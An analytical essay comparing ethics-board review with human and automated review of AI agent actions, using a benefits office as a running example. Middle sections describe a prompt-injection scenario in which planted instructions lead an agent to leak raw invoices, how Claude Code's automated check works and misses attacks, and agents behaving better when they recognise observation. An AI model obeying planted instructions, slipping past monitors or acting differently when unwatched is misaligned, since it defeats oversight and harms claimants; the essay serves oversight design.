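Hunter, in *Proportional ethical review and the identification of ethical issues*, argued against the UK's lighter route while the government was still consulting on it. Before a study can go to light review, someone must find out whether it raises ethical issues, and Hunter thinks only a full committee does that reliably. No one person knows enough about every kind of research. People with different moral views notice different things, so a member who cares most about harm may overlook a weak consent form. Hunter's best evidence is that committee members,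 he says, often read an application, think it harmless, and then hear a colleague point out a serious problem.

Recordings of meetings give the idea only partial support. *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule?* (Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2012) analysed 104 reviews from 20 meetings at ten leading US medical centres. The boards discussed informed consent in 98% of the reviews and raised questions about it or requested changes to it in 88%, but they covered other required topics less evenly. Lidz told Relias Media that the discussions were thoughtful and serious but "sometimes don't cover everything" (*Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*).

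*The Silent Majority* (Candilis, Lidz and colleagues, 2012) found that most board members at eight of these large centres contributed hardly anything to the discussion. Only the chair and the members assigned to read the study in advance contributed substantially. Some surveys put the average board at 15 members or more, and Candilis and colleagues suggest that smaller boards might do equally good work. But members may say nothing either because a study is straightforward or because a few confident people dominate the meeting, as *Institutional Review Board Assessment* points out.

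Members from outside the institution seem to add to a review. Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012), in *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*, found that these members paid more attention to confidentiality than other reviewers did. When they were not a study's assigned reviewers, they concentrated on what the consent form told participants. They offered a non-scientist's reading of the study more than the views of a community.

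The changes that boards request vary widely. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* followed two studies through 35 boards. Fifteen boards wanted changes to the consent documents, often to grammar or wording, and only four wanted changes to the research itself. Green's revisions were also mostly minor. But in *An HIV Prevention Protocol Reviewed at 15 National Sites*, 13 boards raised 82 concerns about a study involving young people, and 72 of these were substantive, possibly because there were more problems to find.

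None of these studies gave the same flawed application to a single reviewer and to a full board, so none measured how much more a board catches. They suggest that most of the value comes from a few people who have prepared, plus one who sees the case differently. The UK's lighter route is close to this, as NRES (2011), the ethics service of the time, required a chair or vice-chair, an expert member and a lay member. The benefits office could likewise have one of its three panel members check the rules, another check the evidence and the third read the case as the claimant would.

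### What a reviewer must see

Adding reviewers doesn't help if the information they are shown leaves out the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, a person had approved a prompt that showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script to run.

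Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much reviewers benefit from better information in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer can see the problem only by connecting the file with the earlier copying step and the user's original instruction.

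Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action and its details | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instruction and a full log in time order | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
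| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The best screen raised detection by 31 percentage points over the worst and took 17 seconds longer, which costs 17 cents of reviewer time at $36 an hour. Most of the gain came from showing more facts. The last step only rearranged them, and its effect is uncertain. After adjustment, it reduced harmful approvals by an estimated eight percentage points, with a plausible range from a 20-point reduction to a four-point increase. When a violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved seven of 30 with each of the fuller screens. A real queue would also contain far fewer harmful requests, and reviewers who rarely see one may look less carefully.

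The facts came from software that recorded the agent's actions without relying on the agent's account. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a plain summary, a colour showing how easily the action can be undone, and a panel with the agent's reasoning. The colour is a good idea, but the reasoning is riskier because an agent can argue well for a bad action. The office should show the reasoning only after the independent evidence, if at all.

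A reviewer deciding whether to approve a benefit cancellation needs to see four things on the screen. The first two are the exact action ("stop the $640 monthly payment from 1 June") and the claimant's name and claim number as they appear in the payment system. The screen should also show whether the office can undo the harm, including when the claimant's rent is due. The fourth is evidence that the agent did not write, such as the post room's record of the renewal letter. If that record shows that the letter went to the claimant's old address, the reviewer can see the mistake in seconds, even if the agent's summary mentions only that she failed to reply.

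### Why people reject plans more often than prompts

Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of single requests. One of several possible explanations is that users pay more attention to plans, which arrive less often, are in ordinary language, and come when the user expects to make a decision.

But a plan also contains more to object to than a single step. If a user would object to 3% of individual steps, and her objections are independent, she would reject 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶) without reading any more carefully. A user who has corrected the plan may also have less reason to refuse the commands that follow.

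A rejection rate therefore can't measure how well people catch danger. The office could test this by planting the same harmful step in some plans and in some single requests, then comparing how often reviewers notice it.

### How Claude Code's automated check works

In auto mode, the agent's file reads and edits inside the project go ahead unchecked, as described earlier. The rest of the process runs as follows:

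1. Software scans the web pages, files and command results that the agent reads. If they seem to contain planted instructions, it adds a warning for the agent.
2. When the agent proposes an action, a separate model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, without the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands.
3. The model first gives a quick yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block if in doubt. If it says no to blocking, the action goes ahead.
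4. If it flags the action, it looks at the same material again and reasons through it. It applies more than twenty blocking rules, then a short list of exceptions, then asks whether the user authorised this action.
5. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. Once the blocks reach the limits given earlier, a person takes over, or the software ends the session if nobody is present.

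The check judges what an action would do, so an agent can't hide a dangerous command by putting it in a script. Some actions are never supposed to pass, such as sending code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to take such an action must leave auto mode or run the command herself.

The second look blocks fewer ordinary actions but misses more harmful ones. In Anthropic's early tests, the quick filter alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions, and the full process blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. If ten actions in 10,000 are harmful, the second look lets through about one more of them and avoids roughly 800 needless blocks. That is worthwhile for ordinary programming, but not if the extra miss destroys a customer database. Because the 17% comes from only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly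 be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. The benefits office would face this problem if a supervisor told an agent to "clear the overdue claims". She might mean that it should send reminders about the claims, while the check might treat her instruction as permission to cancel them.

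Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the check by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the check, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set that Anthropic never saw, the check caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and newly missed about 2% of those it had caught, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had seen. The attacks were harsher than everyday work, so the 7% is a poor guide to the miss rate in ordinary use.

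A second company, Trajectory Labs, tried planted instructions 720 times against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is weaker evidence that the check works than it seems, because Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks with permission checks turned off.

Anthropic admits that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully. This fits its advice that people review high-stakes production changes themselves.

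### Models that review research applications

The evidence on language models in ethics review is much thinner. *Chat-IRB?* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025) describes an early test in which four models reviewed seven case studies. Each model identified several ethical issues in each case, but there were also key omissions, and the testers recommended using models only alongside human reviewers. The paper gives no detection rate, and seven cases would be too few to establish one. The models tested are also well behind today's.

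*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) lists other published work on models in ethics review, including a paper on whether they can judge a study's eligibility for expedited review. It summarizes what models "can" or "could" do but gives no accuracy figures. The closest measured evidence on assigning tiers is still the appliedAI Institute's study of startups, which found a 90% match between models and reviewers, though that figure probably overstates their agreement.

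Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose that boards train models on their own past questions, discussions and decisions. A model could then check applications for missing information, compare them with earlier cases and draft a preliminary analysis, while people made the final decision. This would give boards the searchable record of past decisions they often lack, but it could also preserve their faults. A model trained on the decisions of Green's sites, for example, would learn to send a low-risk study to the full board.

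Porsdam Mann and colleagues also worry that members will think less carefully about a study if they believe a model has already done the hard part, and they call for pilot studies. A useful pilot would add a known flaw to half of 100 old applications, then give all 100 to the model alone, to members alone and to members with the model's analysis. It would report how many flaws each missed and how many false alarms each raised.

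### When a second reviewer helps

Suppose two reviewers each catch 50% of harmful cancellations, and the office stops a cancellation if either objects. If their errors are independent, 25% of harmful cancellations (0.5 × 0.5) get past both reviewers, so together they catch 75%.

Reviewers' errors are rarely independent, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose half of the harmful cancellations leave a clear sign in the file, and each reviewer catches 90% of these. In the other half, the file lacks the crucial fact, and each reviewer catches 10%. Each still catches 50% overall. Two reviewers together catch 99% of the clear cases and 19% of the obscure ones, or only 59% overall. A third reviewer would raise this to just under 64%.

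If *r* is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses, and each misses half, their combined detection rate is

75% − 25% × *r*

The correlation is 0.64 in the example. At a correlation of 1, the reviewers miss exactly the same cases, so the second adds nothing. The correlation can also be negative. If one reviewer reads the file and the other phones the claimant, they may catch different mistakes and together do better than 75%.

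AI reviewers have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

On one set of questions, the nine models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single model. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. On two other sets, the best single model beat the majority vote. Human annotators were more independent by the same measure, equivalent to between four and six independent votes. Judging sentences differs from judging an agent's actions, but an office that buys three models to check its agents should measure how often they miss the same cases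 before it counts them as three independent reviewers.

People with similar backgrounds may share blind spots too. Varga (2013), in *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process*, describes a study of animal research committees at leading US institutions. Most members were animal researchers, and the study concluded that this biased the committees towards approval. One of its authors worked for the campaign group PETA. Outsiders can also become less detached over time. *(Epistemic) Injustice and Resistance in Canadian Research Ethics Governance* quotes a lay member who asked fewer basic questions as she grew comfortable with her expert colleagues.

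How the office combines verdicts matters as much as the number of reviewers. Hunter relies on Condorcet's jury theorem, which holds that a majority of independent voters is more reliable than one voter if each is right more than half the time. Hunter thinks trained reviewers surely meet that condition, since otherwise tossing a coin would be better. But a reviewer can meet it and still miss most of the bad decisions. If 5% of cancellations are wrong, someone who approves them all is right 95% of the time and catches no mistakes.

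If three independent reviewers each catch half of the harmful cases and decide by majority, they catch half, the same as one reviewer alone. If each catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, a majority vote would catch 5%, while a rule that any one reviewer can stop the action would catch 36%. That rule also causes more false alarms, since three reviewers who each wrongly refuse 1% of good actions would together refuse about 3%. Hunter's story of the colleague who spots what everyone else missed is therefore a better argument for panels than the theorem, provided the colleague's objection alone can stop the action.

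Reviewers should record their verdicts before they see anyone else's, to keep their errors independent. Hunter warns that the last of several checkers may relax because the earlier ones found nothing.

### Comparing the arrangements

The office can compare review arrangements for a cancellation with an expected loss of $100. A single review costs $2.40 and the panel costs $54, as in the last section. Suppose an automated check costs one cent and catches 70% of harmful cancellations, and a person who reviews what it lets through catches a quarter of the rest. The person's rate is below the usual half because the remaining cases are probably harder. In Anthropic's trial, people caught 15% of the commands that the automated check caught but only 5% of those it missed.

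| Arrangement | Harm caught | Cost of review | Harm that gets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 50% | $2.40 | $50 | $52 |
| Two people, independent errors | 75% | $4.80 | $25 | $30 |
| Two people, overlapping errors | 59% | $4.80 | $41 | $46 |
| Panel of three | 80% | $54 | $20 | $74 |
| Automated check alone | 70% | $0.01 | $30 | $30 |
| Automated check, then one person | 78% | $2.41 | $22.50 | $25 |

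On these figures, the panel is the worst choice for an ordinary cancellation. Even two people with overlapping errors do better, because they decide separately and avoid the half-hour that each panel member spends. The panel beats that pair only when the expected loss is above $234, and a truly independent pair only when it is above $984.

The automated check is the obvious choice for small actions. A $45 deduction has an expected loss of $1.80, so a $2.40 review would cost more than it could save, while the check would prevent $1.26 of harm for a cent. The check is a weaker choice for cancellations than the table implies, because its errors repeat across similar cases and the office may have decided that a person must approve any action that stops someone's only income.

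Cancellations could reasonably go through an automated check and then to two people who decide separately, with the panel hearing only the cases on which they disagree. If we ignore the automated check, two independent reviewers with the rates above would disagree on about 4% of cancellations. Reviewing the day's 20 cancellations would take about four hours, compared with 30 hours for the full panel. If the panel then wrongly approved a fifth of the harmful cases it heard, the detection rate would be 65%, compared with 75% if a single objection were final. The panel should therefore overrule an objection only on new evidence.

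### The power to refuse

Review protects people only if a reviewer's refusal stops the action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes approval steps that record a click but have no effect on the action that follows. It recommends tracing an action from approval to its final effect, to check that a refusal blocks every path and that any change to the action requires fresh approval. The writer's own approval queue failed this test. The office can run the test by refusing a trial cancellation and checking whether the payment still arrives.

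Reviewers also need to feel free to refuse. *From anonymity to “open doors”* reports that a scientist new to an ethics board was appalled by a colleague's study but unwilling to raise it with him outside the meeting. For this reason, many boards keep reviewers' names from researchers. In the benefits office, a reviewer should not report to the manager whose targets depend on the agent's output, and nobody should count her refusals against her.

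Authority to refuse an agent's action is different from authority to rewrite it. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) tested two AI reviewers on 96 correct and 96 rule-breaking proposals each. When they could overrule freely, they sometimes spoiled correct proposals. Limiting that authority kept one reviewer from spoiling eight correct proposals but prevented two useful repairs. It kept the other from spoiling five, with no useful repairs lost. These gains are small, about three percentage points, but they suggest that any action a reviewer edits should be reviewed again.

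### Appeals and responsibility

Ethics boards are a poor model for appeals. A consensus conference on research with children, reported in *Overcoming burdens in the regulation of clinical research in children*, found no widely accepted way for researchers to challenge a US board's disapproval. In the benefits office, the person with the most reason to appeal is also not the applicant for review but the claimant, who may learn of the decision only when her payment stops.

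A woman whose payments an office has cancelled needs to know what the office decided and on what evidence. Her appeal should go to someone who took no part in the decision, and that person must be able to reverse it. If the office keeps paying her until the appeal is decided, a wrong cancellation will worry her but won't make her lose her home. The office may pay some people for a few extra weeks, but it can often recover that money.

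When an automated check approves a harmful action, no reviewer has made a decision that anyone can question. Surapani and colleagues place operational responsibility on the organisation that configures the agent, sets its policies and gives it access. The benefits office should therefore answer to the claimant, even if it later seeks compensation from the company that built the check.

One named manager should own each rule that lets actions through without human review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* assigns a separate owner to each of seven classes of action. The log should record which version of the check approved the action and who decided that such actions needed no human review. Otherwise, the blame is likely to fall on the junior reviewer who last handled the case, who may have had only four minutes to review it and been shown misleading information.

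## Checking results and moving cases between tiers

The benefits office can use a log to see who let a harmful action through, but it also needs to know whether its reviews prevent harm. Ethics boards have reviewed research for more than fifty years without finding out whether their own reviews do.

### What studies of ethics boards measure

Abbott and Grady (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*, found 43 studies of US boards. Most described how boards were organised, how they worked and how much their decisions varied. They called for clearer expectations of boards and for data on the risks participants actually face.

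*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) searched more widely and found the same gap across 198 studies. Of these, 31% looked at variation between boards, 28% at the time reviews took and 12% at cost. Only four studies (2%) explored the views of research participants, and participant protection was among the least studied outcomes. Sixteen papers discussed quality or effectiveness, but none gave a measurable definition of either. None of the 198 studies was a controlled trial of a review procedure.

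Part of the reason is that the data don't exist. *Managing What You Can't Measure* (Rosenfeld, 2020) points out that no system records how often research harms people, and that it would be hard to trace such harm to a board's decision. Boards can also make such data hard to collect. Nicholls and colleagues mention researchers who had trouble getting ethics approval to follow up approved trials, because the trials' investigators had not consented to let anyone read their applications.

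Officials have repeatedly asked for better measures of effectiveness. Slides from a talk for MPOG (2024), a network of hospitals that studies anaesthesia care, list calls from the HHS inspector general in 1998, the Institute of Medicine in 2001, a presidential bioethics commission in 2011 and GAO in 2023. GAO has since closed its recommendation as implemented, although HHS had consulted advisers and held public meetings but had not adopted a new way to measure effectiveness.

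One of those advisers was SACHRP (2023), the department's committee on research protections. It suggested defining an effective board as one whose well-trained, well-supported members deliberate carefully and don't burden researchers needlessly. This definition describes the qualities of a good board rather than its results. The committee acknowledged the limits of the usual measures, calling members' training a "surrogate endpoint" and noting that inspections tend to focus on what is easy to measure, such as whether enough members attended a meeting.

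Opinion surveys don't fill the gap either. OHRP and FDA's *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (2024) reports a survey, presented by an accreditation body at a federal webinar, in which 73% of administrators thought accreditation had strengthened participant protection. But they all worked for organisations that had chosen to seek accreditation, and only 41% of those invited replied.

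Others want a broader standard. *Flying Blind* (2024) cites interviews in which board members said they did not systematically judge a trial's scientific merit, although a badly designed trial exposes people to risk for nothing. In its policy paper *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*, the philanthropy Arnold Ventures wants Congress to make HHS develop specific metrics for boards to use in assessing a trial's quality.

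AEREO, a consortium founded in 2018 to evaluate ethics boards, still had the question "Do IRBs 'work'?" on its home page in August 2026. Its *Publications and Completed Projects* lists a 2020 analysis of tools for assessing boards and a 2022 paper titled "We measure what we can measure". The consortium is also building a system of precedent, which should make boards more consistent but won't by itself show whether they protect people.

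Nobody can say which tier of review does enough good to justify the resources it uses, so a designer who copies the boards' tiers is copying an untested design. None of this shows that boards fail, because the injuries they prevent can't be counted.

The benefits office can run a randomized trial of review, which boards never had. Suppose its agents propose 100 deductions of a certain kind each day, and the office isn't sure whether they need a reviewer. It could send a random half to a reviewer, let the other half through, and check the results of both. If 2% are harmful and reviewers catch half of those, after 40 working days the office would expect about 40 harmful deductions in the unreviewed group and 20 in the reviewed one, a difference too large to blame on chance. After 20 days it would expect about 20 and 10, which chance could explain. The office should do this only with harms that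 it can put right.

### What an AI review system can measure

| Measure | How the office gets it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Under-tiering | Random audit of logged actions | Errors that the auditor also overlooks |
| Detection rate | Seeded cases | Real harms that are subtler than the seeds |
| Agreement | Two people judge the same case separately | Mistakes that both people make |
| Queue age | Waiting time of every open case | Reviewers who approve without reading |
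| Overturned decisions | Appeals | People who never appeal |
| Incidents | Complaints, corrections and reported losses | Harm that nobody notices |
| Delay and wrongful refusal | Waiting times and second reviews of refused actions | Work that staff stop proposing because they expect a refusal |

Queue age is the easiest measure to collect and the least informative about protection. AEREO's *Effectiveness vs Efficiency* makes this point about boards' review times. An average also hides the longest waits, so *Institutional Review Board Assessment* recommends looking at the full distribution. If 95 of 100 cases clear in ten minutes and five wait a week, the median is ten minutes, even though one of the five may be a correction to an underpaid benefit. Measuring only one team's time can also mislead. According to OHRP and FDA, Penn State's review staff got faster but then found that researchers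 had become slower to respond.

Agreement between boards is useful for finding unclear rules, but Holly Taylor, who moderated the webinar, said it was not an appropriate measure of effectiveness. Laura Stark, who studied three boards closely, explained at the webinar that a board that disagrees with others may be faithfully following its own past decisions.

If few decisions are overturned, the decisions may have been good, or the people hearing appeals may be reluctant to reverse them. Hall, Feske and colleagues, in *Prioritizing initiatives for institutional review board (IRB) quality improvement*, surveyed members and researchers at ten boards for US veterans' hospitals. Members rated their own willingness to reverse earlier decisions as nearly ideal, while researchers rated it as far from ideal. The benefits office can settle such a dispute by adding a few decisions it knows are wrong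 to the appeals and counting how many are reversed.

Incidents matter most to claimants, but they are a noisy measure of review quality. Luke Gelinas, who chairs a board at the review company Advarra, argued at the webinar that participants may be harmed even after a good review, or unharmed after a bad one. He would ask whether the information the board had justified its conclusion. The office can ask the same about a reviewer's decision after a wrongful cancellation. If her screen showed that the renewal letter had gone to an old address, she missed it, possibly because she has too many cases. If it didn't, the office needs to add that information to the screen.

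Wrongful refusals rarely produce a complaint that reaches the review team, so the office has to look for them. If its single reviewers wrongly refuse 1% of the roughly 900 actions they see each day, and each mistake costs $50 in delay and rework, the office loses about $450 a day, compared with the $2,160 it spends on the reviews themselves.

### Auditing the actions nobody reviewed

The office's agents take 9,000 actions a day that go straight to the log. If the office audits a random 1% of them, it checks 90 a day, or 1,800 in 20 working days. If auditors find that nine of those 1,800 belonged in a stricter tier, the estimated error rate is 0.5%, or about 45 actions a day.

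Another sample of 1,800 might have contained five or 14. By the standard method for counts of rare events, a count of nine is consistent with a long-run average of about 4.1 to 17.1 per sample. Dividing those limits by 1,800 gives a 95% range of roughly 0.2% to 0.95%, or about 20 to 85 actions a day. The office therefore knows it has a problem, but not whether handling it would take one reviewer an hour and a half or most of her day, each day.

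At ten minutes a check, the audit takes 15 hours a day, which is the work of two and a half reviewers, and costs $540 a day. If the under-tiered actions have an expected loss of $10 each, like the changes of bank details, sending one to a reviewer who catches half of the harm saves $5 and costs $2.40. Fixing all 45 would then save a net $117 a day, so the $10,800 audit would pay for itself in about 92 working days. At the ends of the range, it would take about 50 or 200 days. This is a reasonable but not obviously good investment for a system that will run for years, and the office could audit less once it has fixed the rules.

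The estimate also assumes that auditors notice every under-tiered action. If they notice half, the true rate is 1%. The office can measure the share they notice by planting known examples in the audit sample.

In a purely random sample, most checks fall where there is little to find. Suppose 8,000 of the logged actions are file openings, and all nine under-tiered cases came from the other 1,000. In the next audit, the office could split its 90 daily checks equally between the two groups. If it finds 40 under-tiered cases in 900 checks of the smaller group, the range narrows to about 32 to 60 a day. It should keep checking some file openings, because the audit is also testing the assumption that they are harmless.

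The FDA had a similar problem with its inspections of ethics boards. According to GAO, the agency found that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it had selected for inspection. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years. Inspecting every ethics board that often would take three times as many inspections as it can manage.

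### How many seeded cases are enough

An audit covers the actions that nobody reviewed, while seeded cases test the reviewers. In Kutz's undercover test, the seeded case was a fake medical device submitted to three ethics boards, one of which approved it. That result is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%, so it gives almost no information about how often boards make such mistakes.

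The benefits office can estimate its reviewers' detection rate far more precisely by planting more seeded cases. If it plants one a day among the 900 single reviews and reviewers catch ten of the first 20, the rate is probably between 27% and 73%. If it plants five a day and they catch 50 of the first 100, the range narrows to 40% to 60%. Reviewing five seeded cases takes only 20 minutes a day in total.

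The office can use the detection rate to estimate how many harmful actions reviewers miss. If reviewers refuse nine harmful actions a day and the detection rate is 50%, another nine get through. At a detection rate of 40%, about 14 would get through, and at 60%, six would.

The seeds should come from real mistakes, with names and dates changed, because a seed that is easier to spot than real errors overstates how well reviewers catch mistakes. If a reviewer approves a seeded action, the software must block it, or the test will stop somebody's benefit.

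Seeds affect the vigilance they measure when real harm is rare. If only one of the 900 actions is harmful on a typical day, five seeds make bad cases six times as common, and reviewers who see more bad cases are likely to pay more attention. An office should therefore keep planting seeds after a good result, because the vigilance that produced it may fade if the seeding stops.

### When an approval stops being valid

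Ethics boards reopen their decision on a study when the study changes, a set period ends, or a reviewer sends it to a higher tier.

Under the Common Rule, one member of a review board can approve a minor change to a study, even if the full board reviewed the original study. Researchers may make a change before it is approved if it removes an immediate danger to participants. Review of AI agents similarly needs to let protective changes happen faster than others. Anyone in the benefits office should be able to move an action to a stricter tier at once, but a move to a lighter tier should wait for evidence and a named manager's approval.

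A reviewer working alone in the benefits office should also be able to send a case up to the panel, as reviewers in the boards' lighter tiers can. The office should count these referrals by type of action. If reviewers refer a third of the cases of one type, the list probably has that type in the wrong tier.

The 2018 revision dropped yearly review (*continuing review*) for much minimal-risk research. Without records of research harms from before or after the change, it is hard to tell whether participants lost any protection. Some boards' yearly reviews were hurried in 1998, so participants may have lost little.

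An expiry date doesn't stop the work by itself. Tsan, Grabenbauer and Nguyen (2016), in *Lapse in Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee Continuing Reviews*, studied the committees that oversee animal research at about 75 US veterans' facilities. In 2012, investigators continued their research in 47% of the cases where a review had lapsed. By 2015 this had fallen to 7%, and the share of reviews that lapsed had fallen to 2.7%, from 5.6% in 2011. The department collected figures on lapses throughout, which may have helped, but the figures track paperwork, not animal welfare. Software can enforce an expiry date more strictly by withdrawing the agent's access when the date passes.

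A yearly date is a poor trigger for an AI agent anyway, because the agent may change several times in a year. The office should reopen its decisions when something relevant changes:

| Change | What the office no longer knows | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| New model | How often the agent makes each kind of mistake | Rerun stored cases and audit more |
| New tool | What the agent can now do, alone or in combination with its other tools | Hold the new actions for a person until someone has tiered them |
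| New use | Whom a mistake would hurt, and how badly | Tier the actions again for that use |
| New benefit rule | Whether earlier approvals still apply | Cancel approvals based on the old rule |

To rerun stored cases, the office gives the new model the same files the old one had and compares their proposed actions, without carrying any out. If the two models differ on 40 of 3,000 cases, people need to check only those 40, provided someone has already checked the old model's answers. The office should run each case several times. Reid and colleagues distinguish an agent's ability to succeed at a task from its reliability, which is consistent success over repeated trials. An agent that gets a case right 90% of the time will usually pass one trial but will pass ten in a row only 35% of the time.

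Stored cases can't show how a new model will use a tool the old one lacked, or what it will do after its own earlier mistakes have changed the file. Existing checks may also work less well on a new model. Reid and colleagues warn that some oversight methods depend on properties of current models that may not last. The office should therefore repeat its tests of the automated check whenever the agent's model changes, even if the check stays the same.

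### Relaxing review as an agent proves reliable

Bengio and colleagues propose that organisations relax approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". They want developers to base these decisions on data about the agent's performance. Relaxing the requirements would free reviewers for cases that need them. But they don't specify how many good results are enough.

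A simple rule gives a minimum. If an agent fails at a rate *p*, and its cases are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, and for small rates that is about

3 / *n*

The office needs 3,000 cases without a failure to show that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 cases, and 30,000 to show that it fails less than once in 10,000.

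The limit should be the harm rate that separates the tiers. Reviewing a bank-detail change costs $2.40, and review catches half of the harmful changes, each of which would cost $2,000. Review therefore stops being worthwhile when fewer than 0.24% of changes are harmful (2.40 / (2,000 × 0.5)). To show that the rate is below this limit, the office needs 1,250 cases with no harmful ones among them (3 / 0.0024), which takes 13 working days at 100 changes a day. If the true rate were still the 0.5% the office first assumed, the chance of seeing 1,250 clean cases in a row would be about one in 500.

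One failure needn't end the attempt, but it raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the office would need nearly 2,000 cases. The office should choose the number of cases in advance, because a team that restarts the count after every failure will eventually get a run without failures by luck.

An agent has to demonstrate reliability separately for each kind of action. Opening 100,000 files without trouble doesn't show that it handles cancellations reliably.

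Somebody must also have checked a case closely for it to count as clean. If the office counts ordinary approvals, it counts every harmful action its reviewers missed as clean. It would then need 2,500 approvals in a row instead of 1,250 if its reviewers catch half of harmful actions, and about 9,200 if they are as inattentive as the testers in the Claude Code trial. This mistake is easy to make because offices already have a record of approvals.

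### When a clean record misleads

Similar cases provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases. Suppose the 3,000 clean cases came in 300 batches of ten, and errors within a batch have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula that equated nine AI judges with 2.2 independent votes, these cases are equivalent to 3,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 545 independent cases. The failure rate could then plausibly be as high as 0.55%, rather than 0.1%. A record from one quiet month may also contain none of the unusual claims that arrive after a factory closes.

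A model update is a bigger problem because the record covers only the old model. The office's agents propose 20 cancellations a day, so 3,000 clean cases take 150 working days. If the supplier replaces the model every 40 working days, the office never reaches 3,000 cases on one model. It can carry over some evidence by rerunning stored cases on the new model, or it can keep an older model for longer. Bengio and colleagues add that agents can change without an update. They list agents that improve themselves through experience as an open problem because such agents keep changing. They also cite work in which particular incidents stored in an agent's memory made it less safe. Clearing the memory between tasks would make past results a better guide, but the agent would also lose anything useful it had learned.

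When a harm is rare but severe, no realistic track record is long enough to justify dropping review. Suppose an agent sends 100 emails a day to outside auditors, and one wrong attachment could expose every claimant's file, at a cost of $2 million. A $2.40 review that catches half of these errors is worthwhile if at least 2.4 emails in a million contain one. Showing that the error rate is lower would take 1.25 million emails without an error, or about 50 years. The office would do better to limit what the agent can attach, so that a mistake can expose only one file.

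The record may also reflect conditions that end when the office relaxes its review. An agent that waits for approval of every action can easily infer that someone is watching. Bengio and colleagues list *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise a test, among the behaviours that now make safety testing difficult in practice. If an agent behaves better under observation, 3,000 clean cases may overstate how well it will behave under lighter review.

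The office can test for this by removing the signs of review from a random half of the cases while secretly holding every action for checking. Three failures in 3,000 openly reviewed cases and 15 in 3,000 apparently unreviewed ones would be strong evidence of a difference. Equal numbers would be reassuring but not conclusive, because a capable agent might realise that its actions were still being checked. Only random audits after the change can show what the agent does when review really is lighter.

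For the same reason, the office should relax review in steps. It could first stop reviewing half of the bank-detail changes, then 90%, choosing at random which ones still wait for a person's review. At 10%, it would still check ten changes a day, or about 200 a month.

The office also needs a rule for returning cases to full review. Suppose it returns all bank-detail changes to full review after two failures in a month's 200 checks. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, this would happen by chance in fewer than 2% of months. If the rate has risen to 1%, the rule would catch the rise within the first month about 59% of the time. A stricter rule of one failure would catch it 87% of the time, but would also raise a false alarm in about 18% of months. The office should probably choose the stricter rule, because a false alarm leads only to some extra reviewing, while a missed rise in failures means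 claimants lose their payments.
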